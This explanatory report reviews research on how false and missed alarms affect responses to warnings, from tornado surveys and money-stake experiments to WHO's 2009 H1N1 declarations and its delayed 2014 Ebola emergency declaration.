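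Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households in 17 US counties within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and 804 people told them what they had done. The odds that someone had taken any protective action fell by about 2% for each extra percentage point in their county's false-alarm ratio. If 70% of people would act at one ratio, about 66% would act at a ratio ten points higher. The effect on taking shelter was stronger, with ten extra points cutting the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. But having no family emergency plan reduced the odds of acting as much as raising the ratio by nearly 40 points.

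These estimates suggest that the Weather Service's change of policy did little to make people more responsive. If 70% of people would have acted on a warning before the change, the three-point fall in the false-alarm ratio between 2011 and 2015 would raise that share to only about 71%, while the official hit rate fell by 17 points. The gain would be larger if people's response depends on the number of false alarms they experience, which fell by about a third per tornado, rather than on the ratio.

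The study has two weaknesses that matter more than its low response rate of 11%. Its 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so it compares just 17 false-alarm ratios, and the regressions do not appear to allow for this. The ratios also included the year of the event. A tornado would have lowered a county's ratio and given its residents a visible reason to take shelter, so some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may be an effect of real tornadoes. Trainor and colleagues believed they had the first direct quantitative evidence linking false-alarm ratios to protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

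A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the same link. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in four rounds. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. The study concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown.

The researchers also found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. This is hard to interpret, because the two beliefs should have opposite effects. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely give higher answers to both questions and also take more precautions, or perhaps many respondents understood the questions differently from the researchers.

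Research on other hazards has mostly found no effect either. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier false alarms made no significant difference to later decisions, including Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's 1998 study of repeated hurricane evacuation orders. They report the same for floods and for a study that gave residents of Austin, Texas, hypothetical tornado scenarios. Before about 2009, most specialists thought the cry-wolf effect was largely a myth.

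### Experiments with money at stake

Experiments can assign people at random to good and bad warning systems, which field studies cannot do. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington had 354 psychology students each play a company with a contract to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Some students received advice on whether to salt, based on past forecasts for two cities in Washington State.

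For some students, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms, and for others, 38 of 56 (68%) were. The students with more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and ended up with less money. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate.

The difference of four percentage points meant nine more false alarms, an increase of nearly a third. Only two of the 11 additional recommendations came before a real freeze. Following all 11 would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties, so the students had some reason to be sceptical.

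When LeClerc and Joslyn also told students the probability of freezing, compliance and decision quality improved more than they did when there were fewer false alarms. This may be the experiment's most useful result for a certifier, because it suggests that a low threshold harms credibility less if the audience can see how uncertain each warning is.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, looked more closely at why probabilities help. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game based on the cost-loss rule. In each round a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied between rounds but averaged 50%. For half of the students protection cost 75 tokens, so their best choice without further information was to take the risk. Following a warning therefore meant departing from what they would normally do, as following an emergency declaration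 does. Some students saw the probability for the round, some only advice, some both and some neither.

| Protection costs 75 tokens | Neither | Advice only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid when paying was best** | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| **Took the risk when that was best** | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |

Plain advice was slightly better at getting people to stick with their usual choice, and probabilities were much better at getting them to change it. The pattern was similar when protection cost only 25 tokens and the usual choice was to pay. Students who saw probabilities then chose not to pay in 94% of the rounds where they should not have paid, compared with 68% for students who saw only advice.

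Misleading forecasts explain part of the gap. Bolton and Katok counted the earlier rounds in which the forecast had pointed to a choice that turned out wrong. They estimated that ten more such rounds lowered the odds that a student would follow the next call to change course. The odds fell by about 42% if the student saw probabilities and by about 61% if the student saw only advice. Showing probabilities therefore weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not remove it. The effect was somewhat larger when protection cost more.

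The mistakes did not make students less willing to follow a forecast that told them to carry on as usual. Bolton and Katok suggest that people who lose confidence in a forecast do what they would have done without it. An audience that normally does nothing will therefore ignore alarms from a discredited certifier but accept its reassurances.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a larger experiment that separated false alarms from missed ones. In July 2020, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom were recruited to play through ten imaginary seasons. They began each season with 500 points and a forecast of the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if the probability was 60% or more. They then stated the most they would pay for protection. Anyone without protection lost all 500 points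 if extreme weather occurred.

For nine seasons, a third of the participants received accurate forecasts, a third received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. In the tenth season, every group received accurate forecasts without being told they were accurate. The table shows the average amount each group was then willing to pay.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | False alarms | Missed alarms | Offer after a warning | Offer after no warning |
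|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 13% of seasons | 13% of seasons | 330 points | 170 points |
| **Often exaggerated** | 48% | 14% | 305 points | 170 points |
| **Often understated** | 13% | 47% | 349 points | 202 points |

The cry-wolf effect exists but is small. After a warning, people with a history of false alarms offered 25 points less than people with accurate forecasts, a drop of about 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation. They had each experienced about three more false alarms, so the drop was about 2.5% for each extra false alarm, far less than a credibility cost K of 5 would imply.

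People also reacted much less than the record justified. In the group with exaggerated forecasts, only 42% of warnings came true, compared with about 75% in the accurate group. Someone who judged warnings purely by that record and did not mind risk would have offered about 210 points instead of 370. Most participants seem to have kept believing the stated probabilities, which affected offers more than the history of errors did in all three groups.

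Small effects may still matter if they last. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offers about as much as false alarms in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues concluded that people do not regain lost trust in warnings, but their experiment had only ten rounds and took about ten minutes, so it cannot show what happens over years. The false alarms also came from a forecaster who gave the wrong probabilities. The experiment didn't test how people respond to the different kind of false alarm that occurs when a certifier declares an emergency at a correctly estimated probability of 10%.

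Experiments on machine alarms are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched for road hazards using warning sounds. They ignored the sounds once some were false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. The article also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one of these studies, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

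### Missed alarms and trust

Because reducing false alarms tends to increase missed alarms, certifiers also need to know how people react to missed alarms. Most studies don't examine this, but those that do suggest that missed alarms do at least as much damage as false alarms.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed residents of a US region about false alarms and missed tornadoes. People who thought the tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' summary of the results, trust was lower among people who perceived more false alarms and among those who perceived more missed tornadoes. The evidence is only a correlation, and people who already dislike the Weather Service may remember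 more of its mistakes.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, too many false alarms also made people less willing to follow the advice. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, compliance fell as well when advice with fewer false alarms missed more freezes.

In the ten-season experiment, missed alarms had a different effect, making people trust the forecasts less but protect themselves more. When they had no warning, people whose forecasts had often understated the danger offered 32 points more for protection than people with accurate forecasts, which makes sense, since they had learned not to trust a forecast without a warning. They also offered 19 points more when they had a warning, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had predicted they would offer less.

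That may improve safety, but after a warning these participants also paid less attention to the forecast probability of danger, and tended to spend heavily whether it was 60% or 85%. If a body misses emergencies, people may therefore stop listening to it and take their own precautions, including some that are needless. The effect also faded, since missed alarms in the last three seasons mattered more than earlier ones.

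Members of the public seem to resent missed alarms more than false ones. In *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) collected 1,424 votes from visitors to two open days at the German weather service. Visitors graded invented forecasts on the German school scale, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Forecasts that had made people cancel plans needlessly averaged 3.36, and those that had left people facing worse weather than they expected averaged 3.85. The gap persisted when the forecaster had made the same mistake of predicting a storm in the wrong place. A storm forecast for the visitor's area that struck elsewhere got 3.17, while one forecast for elsewhere that struck the visitor's area got 3.69.

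The sample was not representative, since people who visit a weather service on a Saturday are probably more interested in weather than most, and only spoiled outings were at stake. Still, the result agrees with European survey evidence that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite, in which potential users of seasonal forecasts were willing to accept many false alarms in return for warnings of extreme conditions. But people who resent a missed storm and give it a bad mark may still heed the next warning.

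### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some use the actual false-alarm ratio and others use the ratio people perceive, and the two are almost unrelated. When Trainor and colleagues asked people how often false alarms happened in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, but the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. Lim and colleagues also found no correlation between perceived and actual ratios, and their respondents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were. However, Ripberger and colleagues found that experience, along with knowledge and background, explained part of people's perceptions.

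People in the telephone survey may have given low answers partly because of when they were asked. Fourteen of the 17 events involved a real tornado, and people who have just seen one are unlikely to complain about needless warnings. People with more confidence in their local forecasters also reported fewer false alarms, regardless of the county's record. A certifier with a good reputation may therefore be able to make several mistakes before people start keeping track of them.

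If people do not know the actual ratio, it is harder to explain how it could affect their behaviour. Repeated false alarms might make them slower to react without their knowing why. Or the link that Trainor and colleagues found may come from something else that varies between counties. Their data cannot separate these explanations, but the larger southeastern surveys did not find the same link, which favours the second.

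Near misses widen the gap between official records and people's experience. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. Many residents use a more forgiving standard. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these accused forecasters of lying. About 2% denied that false alarms exist. If a tornado flattens a barn just outside the warned area, the warning officially counts as false, but the neighbours may think the forecasters did well.

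Some people may also count a correct warning as a false alarm. A tornado is narrow, so it misses most of the people who heard the warning.

A near miss can also make people less careful without making them distrust the warning. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the first shock without much damage tended to assume that later ones would also do them little harm. They might have believed the warning and still seen no need to prepare. Surveys that ask only about trust would miss this, and in casualty figures it might look like a cry-wolf effect.

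The burden of responding also matters. Going to the basement for half an hour takes little effort, so people may do it even if they expect a false alarm. Bolton and Katok found a larger cry-wolf effect when protection cost more, which suggests that false alarms should discourage people more from responding to hurricane warnings, since evacuating means paying for fuel and hotels and leaving their homes unguarded. But Dow and Cutter found no significant effect for hurricanes. One possible reason is that people can follow a hurricane on television for days. If it turns away at the last moment, they can see why officials ordered the evacuation and how close the storm came.

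In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. She writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that warnings for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at triggering early action over time. According to Trainor and colleagues, the Weather Service has no routine way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

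Explanations do not always help, though. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how they had derived the advice from the cost, the loss and the probability. This made little difference, while showing students the probability itself again made them much more willing to change course. Explaining a formula in advance apparently cannot replace telling people how uncertain each warning is. It also differs from Mackie's recommendation, which is to tell people afterwards what went wrong.

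An explanation for a false alarm probably protects credibility only if it shows that the warning was reasonable given the evidence. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a large dam. In July 2020 a crew working on the town's warning system set it off by accident. Sirens sounded for more than 40 minutes, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and the roads filled with people trying to leave. Nautilus reports that seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and nobody joined him. The residents knew that the system was faulty, so they had good reason to ignore it.

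Carnation is an anecdote, and residents could check their phones before deciding to leave. But it is close to the worst case, with eight false alarms and no real dam failure. The local senior centre, by contrast, learned its evacuation procedure better as a result. People in Hawaii were similarly divided after a mistaken alert in January 2018 warned of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct. In a later survey, at least one person said they could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

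Finally, the studies measure different things. Deaths depend on the strength of buildings and the speed of ambulances as well as on who took shelter. People asked about a hypothetical warning face no consequences for their answers, so they may describe what they think they ought to do. The experiments pay people according to their choices and can establish cause and effect, but participants risk losing only a few pounds or dollars. People may take more care when their lives are at risk, in which case the experiments overstate the effect, or they may be too busy or frightened to weigh the evidence at all.

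The evidence supports a modest cry-wolf effect from repeated false alarms, at least when warnings give only instructions and nobody explains the mistakes. It doesn't support the steep loss of response that Roulston and Smith assumed in the simplest version of their model. Most US tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still take shelter.

### Rare declarations and expert audiences

None of these researchers studied how governments respond to emergency declarations, so applying their results to governments takes some guesswork. The most obvious difference is the number of repetitions. Bolton and Katok's students saw 100 forecasts, and a county in tornado country may have several warnings a year. Nine PHEICs are too few for any government to learn a false-alarm ratio, so the gradual decline in response seen in the experiments has little chance to begin.

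A single mistaken PHEIC could matter much more than a single false tornado warning. The tornado warning is one of thousands, while the PHEIC would be one of only nine and would attract years of scrutiny. Its effect would depend largely on whether reviewers judged the declaration unjustified or merely unneeded. Mackie's distinction between one false alarm and many gives some reason for optimism, provided WHO can show why it acted.

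Volcanoes offer a closer comparison than tornadoes, because volcanic evacuations are rare, expensive and based on expert advice. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. The feared eruption at La Soufrière never came, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. The three failures to warn brought lasting criticism. These are only four cases, and the missed eruptions killed people, so the greater anger about them is unsurprising. Still, the cases suggest that a single false alarm need not ruin an expert body's reputation, even when it is very expensive.

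Expertise should also help. A health ministry has epidemiologists who can read the evidence behind a declaration and judge whether it was reasonable. They can make better use of a probability than a student in a laboratory experiment or a family listening to a siren. They also have other sources of information, so they don't have to rely only on the certifier's record.

But the officials who understand the evidence seldom control the budget. Ministers have to defend the cost of a response to voters, who may remember only that the last emergency never arrived. Responding is expensive and doing nothing is the usual choice, and Bolton and Katok's results suggest that false alarms do the most damage under those conditions. A previous false alarm also gives a reluctant government an excuse not to respond, whether or not anybody there believes it.

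Missed alarms might have the opposite effect on governments. If governments behaved like the participants who had received too few warnings, they would impose their own measures without waiting for WHO, and with less regard for how serious WHO said the danger was. Some governments went beyond WHO's advice in 2009. A certifier worried about needless trade bans therefore cannot assume that holding back a declaration will prevent them.

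A loss of credibility weakens only the part of a declaration that depends on persuasion. Even if a government stops believing WHO, the Director-General can still release contingency money, and the duties that a declaration creates under the Regulations remain in force. The more a declaration does automatically, the less the cry-wolf effect weakens it, but a false alarm then does more direct harm because the measures take effect whether or not anyone believes in the emergency.

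## The 2009 influenza declaration and the charge that it was a false alarm

WHO's first PHEIC, for an outbreak of a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu), led to the best-known accusation that WHO had raised a false alarm. WHO made two declarations about the outbreak, though critics often treat them as one. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a PHEIC on 25 April 2009 and announced on 11 June that a pandemic had begun. The declarations had different criteria and consequences, and the main complaints are about the second.

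### The PHEIC of 25 April

Mexican authorities noticed an unusual number of flu-like illnesses in mid-March 2009. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that patients in Mexico and two children in California had caught the same new virus. The fullest account of what followed is the World Health Organization's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), which contains the report of a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. By 24 April, Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, including 59 deaths, though most of the cases were unconfirmed. The United States had seven confirmed cases.

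There was fairly strong evidence that the virus could spread, since it was already in two countries and passed between people easily enough to cause outbreaks. Evidence of its severity was contradictory. In Mexico it was making young, previously healthy people severely ill, while both Californian children had recovered without trouble. Dividing 59 deaths by 1,000 cases gives a high fatality rate of about 6%, but nobody knew how many mild cases had gone uncounted in Mexico, or how many of the deaths were due to the new virus.

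The Emergency Committee agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC and asked for better data. Chan's only recommendation that day cost little to follow. She asked countries to look harder for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness and severe pneumonia. Some governments did much more, and in a later WHO survey, 6 of 56 countries admitted restricting animals or goods from affected countries. But the chronology by Fineberg's committee places the first cancelled flights and trade bans before the declaration, so they would probably have happened without it.

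The legal definition of a PHEIC sets no minimum number of deaths, and a new influenza virus that had already crossed a border clearly met that definition.

### The pandemic announcement of 11 June

The June announcement came from a different system, the six-phase scale in WHO's guidance on influenza planning, in which phase 6 meant that a pandemic was under way. Phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. The Emergency Committee had left the scale at phase 3 on 25 April. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 on 29 April.

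By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 laboratory-confirmed cases, and the virus was spreading in Australia and South America as well as in the northern hemisphere. If anything, the announcement was late. When the count was about 13,000, Katz wrote that the virus was almost certainly already spreading within some countries that blamed their cases on travellers. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, later recalled that several governments had pleaded with WHO at its annual assembly in May not to declare phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission. The reviewers wrote to the committee's 15 members, and eight replied. Some thought the announcement had come too late, and none thought it had come too early.

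By then WHO knew more about the virus's severity, and most of the evidence was reassuring. On 11 May it had reported that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people, although the severe cases were strikingly young. Two days before the announcement, Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's response, told reporters that phase 6 would mean the virus was spreading more widely, not that it was making people sicker. On 11 June Chan said that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, often without treatment.

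### What the Council of Europe alleged

The most prominent attack came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians from 47 countries that is separate from the European Union. In December 2009 one of its members, the German epidemiologist Wolfgang Wodarg, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British Labour politician, to investigate.

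Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, complained that health authorities had exaggerated the danger, that governments had wasted money as a result, and that WHO was hiding who had advised it. He suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision, but offered no direct evidence of this. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted most of his conclusions on 24 June 2010. In its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Assembly said that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the seriousness of the pandemic at the outset.

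That is hard to reconcile with what Chan and Fukuda said in June. The alarming numbers that Flynn cites came from other sources. Britain's Department of Health, for instance, spoke of about 65,000 deaths and later cut the figure to 1,000. By January 2010, Britain had recorded 360 deaths.

The complaint about money has more substance. Several European governments had signed what Flynn calls "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers, which would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Some were signed in 2006 and 2007, after the bird flu scare. WHO therefore certified the trigger for contracts to which it was not a party. The PHEIC in April did not activate them, but the move to phase 6 did.

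France ordered 94 million doses, enough for 47 million people to have two each, and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people had been vaccinated. The final bill for vaccines was €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated, and France still had 25 million doses that would expire by the end of the year. Germany, Britain, Italy and Ireland also reported vaccinating only about a tenth of their populations.

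Much of the surplus had causes unrelated to WHO's announcement. Governments had assumed when ordering that everyone would need two doses, but tests later showed that one was usually enough. The vaccine also arrived slowly, and many people had lost interest by the time it was plentiful. Phase 6 also did not oblige governments without contracts to buy vaccine. Poland refused to buy any because the manufacturers wanted the state to accept responsibility for side effects and were asking two to three times the price of ordinary flu vaccine.

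Outside the rich countries, vaccine was in short supply. WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but it had no donated vaccine to send until late February 2010, five months after the first vaccination campaigns began.

### Whether severity belonged to the definition

Flynn also argued that WHO could announce a pandemic only because it had just removed severity from the definition. His main evidence was a page on WHO's website that, since 2003, had described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO deleted those words without telling readers.

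Doshi concluded in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) that both sides were partly right. WHO had never had a formal definition of pandemic influenza to change. In June 2009 it applied the phase 6 criteria from its planning guidance, which it had rewritten twice since 1999. Each version set different conditions for declaring a pandemic.

| Guidance | Type of virus | Spread | Severity |
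|---|---|---|---|
| **1999** | New subtype | Several outbreaks in one country and spread to others | Serious illness and deaths likely in at least one group |
| **2005** | New subtype | Increased and sustained spread in the general population | Not a condition for phase 6, but a possible factor in choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5 |
| **2009** | New mixture of existing strains is enough | Sustained community outbreaks in two WHO regions | Not a condition, but WHO should assess it separately |

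Severity was therefore no longer a condition for the top phase by 2005, four years before the new virus was detected. The 2009 revision took 17 months, and WHO had published a draft for comment in the autumn of 2008. The final version came out on 25 April 2009, the day WHO declared the PHEIC, which looked suspicious but seems to have been a coincidence.

The new guidance also dropped the 2005 requirement that a pandemic virus be a new subtype of influenza, and that change did matter. Other H1N1 viruses had been circulating in people for decades, so, as Doshi points out, the 2009 virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the old rules. Flynn was right that the new guidance made the announcement possible, but wrong about which change was responsible.

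The European Union's disease agency, ECDC, sided with WHO. ECDC's *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza* cites a standard dictionary of epidemiology, which defines a pandemic by how widely a disease spreads, and blames the confusion on less informed readers who mistook a description for a definition. The paper is right about the dictionary but unfair to the readers, because WHO itself had led people to expect a catastrophe. The description had stood at the top of WHO's page for six years, and a 2005 WHO document stated that "large numbers of deaths will occur" in a pandemic.

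Doshi's more important argument is that it is unclear why declaring a pandemic should trigger governments' special plans if the word "pandemic" implies nothing about severity. Governments have those plans because they expect pandemics to be worse than ordinary flu. Klaus Stoehr, who ran WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, made a similar point in remarks that Flynn quotes. He said that the planning had always assumed a severe event, and that phase 6 was supposed to make governments start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

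Many of those plans had been written with H5N1 bird flu in mind, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The new virus spread easily but killed few of the people it infected. Because the scale measured only spread, governments couldn't tell from it that they were using the wrong plan.

### What the Fineberg review found

The review committee interviewed staff, advisers and drug companies and saw WHO's internal documents. It reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decisions or tried to. It also observed that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that WHO hurried to make money for vaccine manufacturers.

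The committee was not wholly independent. WHO had set it up, and Flynn objected that some of its members, including Mackenzie, appeared to have sat on the Emergency Committee whose work they were reviewing. Mackenzie later resigned from the review. Such an inquiry can also miss influence that leaves no trace in documents. But the review had far better access than Flynn, who could not find out who the advisers were.

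Fineberg's committee largely agreed with the critics about that secrecy. WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members confidential until the emergency ended on 10 August 2010. It then emerged that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, though WHO had considered none serious enough to exclude anyone. Mackenzie defended the confidentiality, arguing that companies and governments would otherwise have put enormous pressure on the members. The reviewers understood this but decided that WHO should have published the names from the start. Anonymity might work for a one-day panel, but the Emergency Committee served for more than 15 months while suspicion grew.

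WHO also defended itself badly. It did not respond to the charge that it was helping the drug industry until December 2009, almost five months after the charge was first made. It also refused to admit its real mistakes, such as the unexplained change to the website, which made its denials of the unfounded accusations less believable.

The reviewers' other main criticism was that WHO never described severity in a consistent, measurable way. It used words such as "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, and applied them both to individual patients' illness and to the pandemic as a whole. After announcing phase 6, WHO stopped holding regular press conferences on the pandemic and sent most of its extra communications staff back to their usual jobs. It did so just when contracts were taking effect and governments most needed to hear that spread and severity were different. The committee recommended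 that WHO develop measures of severity and simplify its phases. According to *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* (2018), WHO has since built a tool that rates transmissibility, seriousness of disease and impact separately.

### How many people died

By April 2010, countries had reported more than 17,900 laboratory-confirmed deaths. This is a severe undercount, since most people who die of influenza are never tested. In *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013) used death records and virus surveillance to estimate that 123,000 to 203,000 people died in the last nine months of 2009, roughly seven to eleven times the confirmed count. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* also reports this range.

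*Assessment of Influenza Severity in Bhutan by Using WHO Framework Pandemic Influenza* (2025) puts respiratory deaths from seasonal influenza at 290,000 to 650,000 in a typical year. The comparison with the pandemic is rough because the methods and periods differ, but the pandemic evidently did not kill more people than seasonal influenza does. It was also much milder than the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed an estimated one to four million people each.

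The total does not show how much younger the victims were than those of seasonal flu, which mostly kills the old. In the United States, 87% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65. Children were seven times more likely to die than in a typical flu season, and adults of working age were 12 times more likely. A Dutch study, *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, likewise found a moderate impact overall but high mortality in young children. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make the pandemic look worse, though still far less severe than the disaster governments had planned for.

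### Which alarm was false

The PHEIC was not a false alarm by either test. The evidence on 25 April met the legal definition, and the virus later reached more than 200 countries and territories.

The June announcement was also true. WHO said that the virus was spreading in several regions, which it was, and that the illness was moderate, which it mostly was. The false alarm arose because many people mistook a statement about spread for one about severity. The sleeping contracts made the same mistake legally binding, because they tied purchases to spread alone.

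WHO shares the blame for this misunderstanding. It had designed the scale, encouraged governments to base their plans on it and told the public for years that pandemics were catastrophic. The vaccine purchases were therefore a predictable result of announcing phase 6. Setting separate conditions for spread and severity in the contracts would have been a better remedy than delaying phase 6 further, because a delay would have made the announcement late for any country that needed to know about the spread.

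Whether governments were right to buy so much vaccine is a separate question. Fineberg's committee argued that criticism should rest only on what people knew at the time, and that severity was still very uncertain when countries had to order. It pointed to a study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico, of whom 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. It also cited a scenario in which US presidential advisers put American deaths at 30,000 to 90,000. The midpoint of that range proved about five times too high.

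The scenario dates from August, two months after WHO declared phase 6. The Mexican study followed patients until 1 June, so its final results can hardly have been available to the Emergency Committee ten days later. Patients in hospital are also sicker than most people with flu. Both sources help to explain why officials stayed worried through the summer, but they are weak evidence of what WHO knew on 11 June.

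But the case for ordering vaccine doesn't depend on them. Vaccine takes months to make, and the first doses were ready only in late September, so a government that waited for clear evidence of severity would have had to wait behind those that had already ordered. Fukuda told the Assembly that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine than a severe one with too little. The cost-loss rule partly supports this. If France thought there was a 10% chance of a severe pandemic, its final bill of €365 million was worth paying as long as the vaccine would have prevented more than €3.65 billion of harm in such a pandemic. A severe pandemic could easily do that much damage, although vaccine that arrived in the autumn would have prevented only part of it.

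The slow winding down of the response is harder to defend. Stoehr thought WHO had failed to read the signs from the southern hemisphere, which had its flu season in the middle of 2009. WHO kept the pandemic at phase 6 until August 2010, and the Assembly complained that WHO had been unwilling to revise its prognosis. Even if the original orders were sensible, a clear statement in the autumn that the danger was smaller than feared would have helped governments. France cancelled more than half its order, which shows that money could still be saved.

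The Assembly also warned that the affair would reduce confidence in health advice, which might be disastrous if the next pandemic was more severe. Ebola began to spread in West Africa less than four years after this criticism.

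## Why the 2014 Ebola declaration came late

WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, four and a half months after it announced the outbreak. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. In Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response*, Ashish Jha, who helped to set up an independent inquiry, calls WHO's delay in sounding the alarm the most egregious failure. WHO's internal emails point mostly to reasons other than the common explanation, which is that the criticism of 2009 had made WHO afraid of raising another false alarm. That fear may still have played some part.

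### From the first cases to the declaration

The virus spread unnoticed in south-eastern Guinea from December 2013. On 14 March 2014, news of a "mysterious disease" reached Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity with 20 years' experience of Ebola. According to MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015), one of its epidemiologists suspected Ebola because the patients had hiccups, and a laboratory in Europe confirmed it a week later. Detection took about three months, confirmation took one week, and the decision to declare an emergency took another 20 weeks.

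WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) announced the outbreak on 23 March. A fuller notice, WHO's *Ebola virus disease in Guinea* (2014), added that four health workers were among the victims and that there were suspected cases in the capital, Conakry, and near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. The table combines WHO's counts with figures from Infection Control Today's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (2014) for April and MSF's *Ebola in West Africa* for June.

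| Date | Cases | Deaths | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **22 March** | 49 | 29 | Guinea declares the outbreak |
| **17 April** (Guinea only) | 203 | 129 | WHO gives it grade 2 of 3 on an internal scale |
| **1 June** (Guinea and Sierra Leone) | 407 | 214 | WHO staff in Africa propose a PHEIC |
| **About 20 June** | 528 | 337 | MSF says the epidemic is out of control |
| **6 July** | 844 | 518 | |
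| **4 August** | 1,711 | 932 | WHO declares a PHEIC four days later |

MSF called the outbreak unprecedented on 31 March because the cases were scattered over a wide area. WHO's spokesman contradicted this the next day. In private, some WHO staff were just as worried as MSF, according to internal emails and memos obtained by the Associated Press (CBS News, *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*). In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to headquarters in Geneva that they were seeing only the tip of an iceberg. He asked for half a dozen experienced responders, under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Another official, Stella Chungong, called for a drastic change of course. WHO then sent Pierre Formenty, one of its leading Ebola specialists, whose team found patients all over Conakry with no known link to other cases.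 He concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

Reported cases then fell, and for a few weeks MSF's warning looked like a false alarm. Liberia found no new cases between 9 April and the end of May. MSF moved its Liberian team back to Guinea, several other aid groups left the region, and WHO wound down its network of outside experts.

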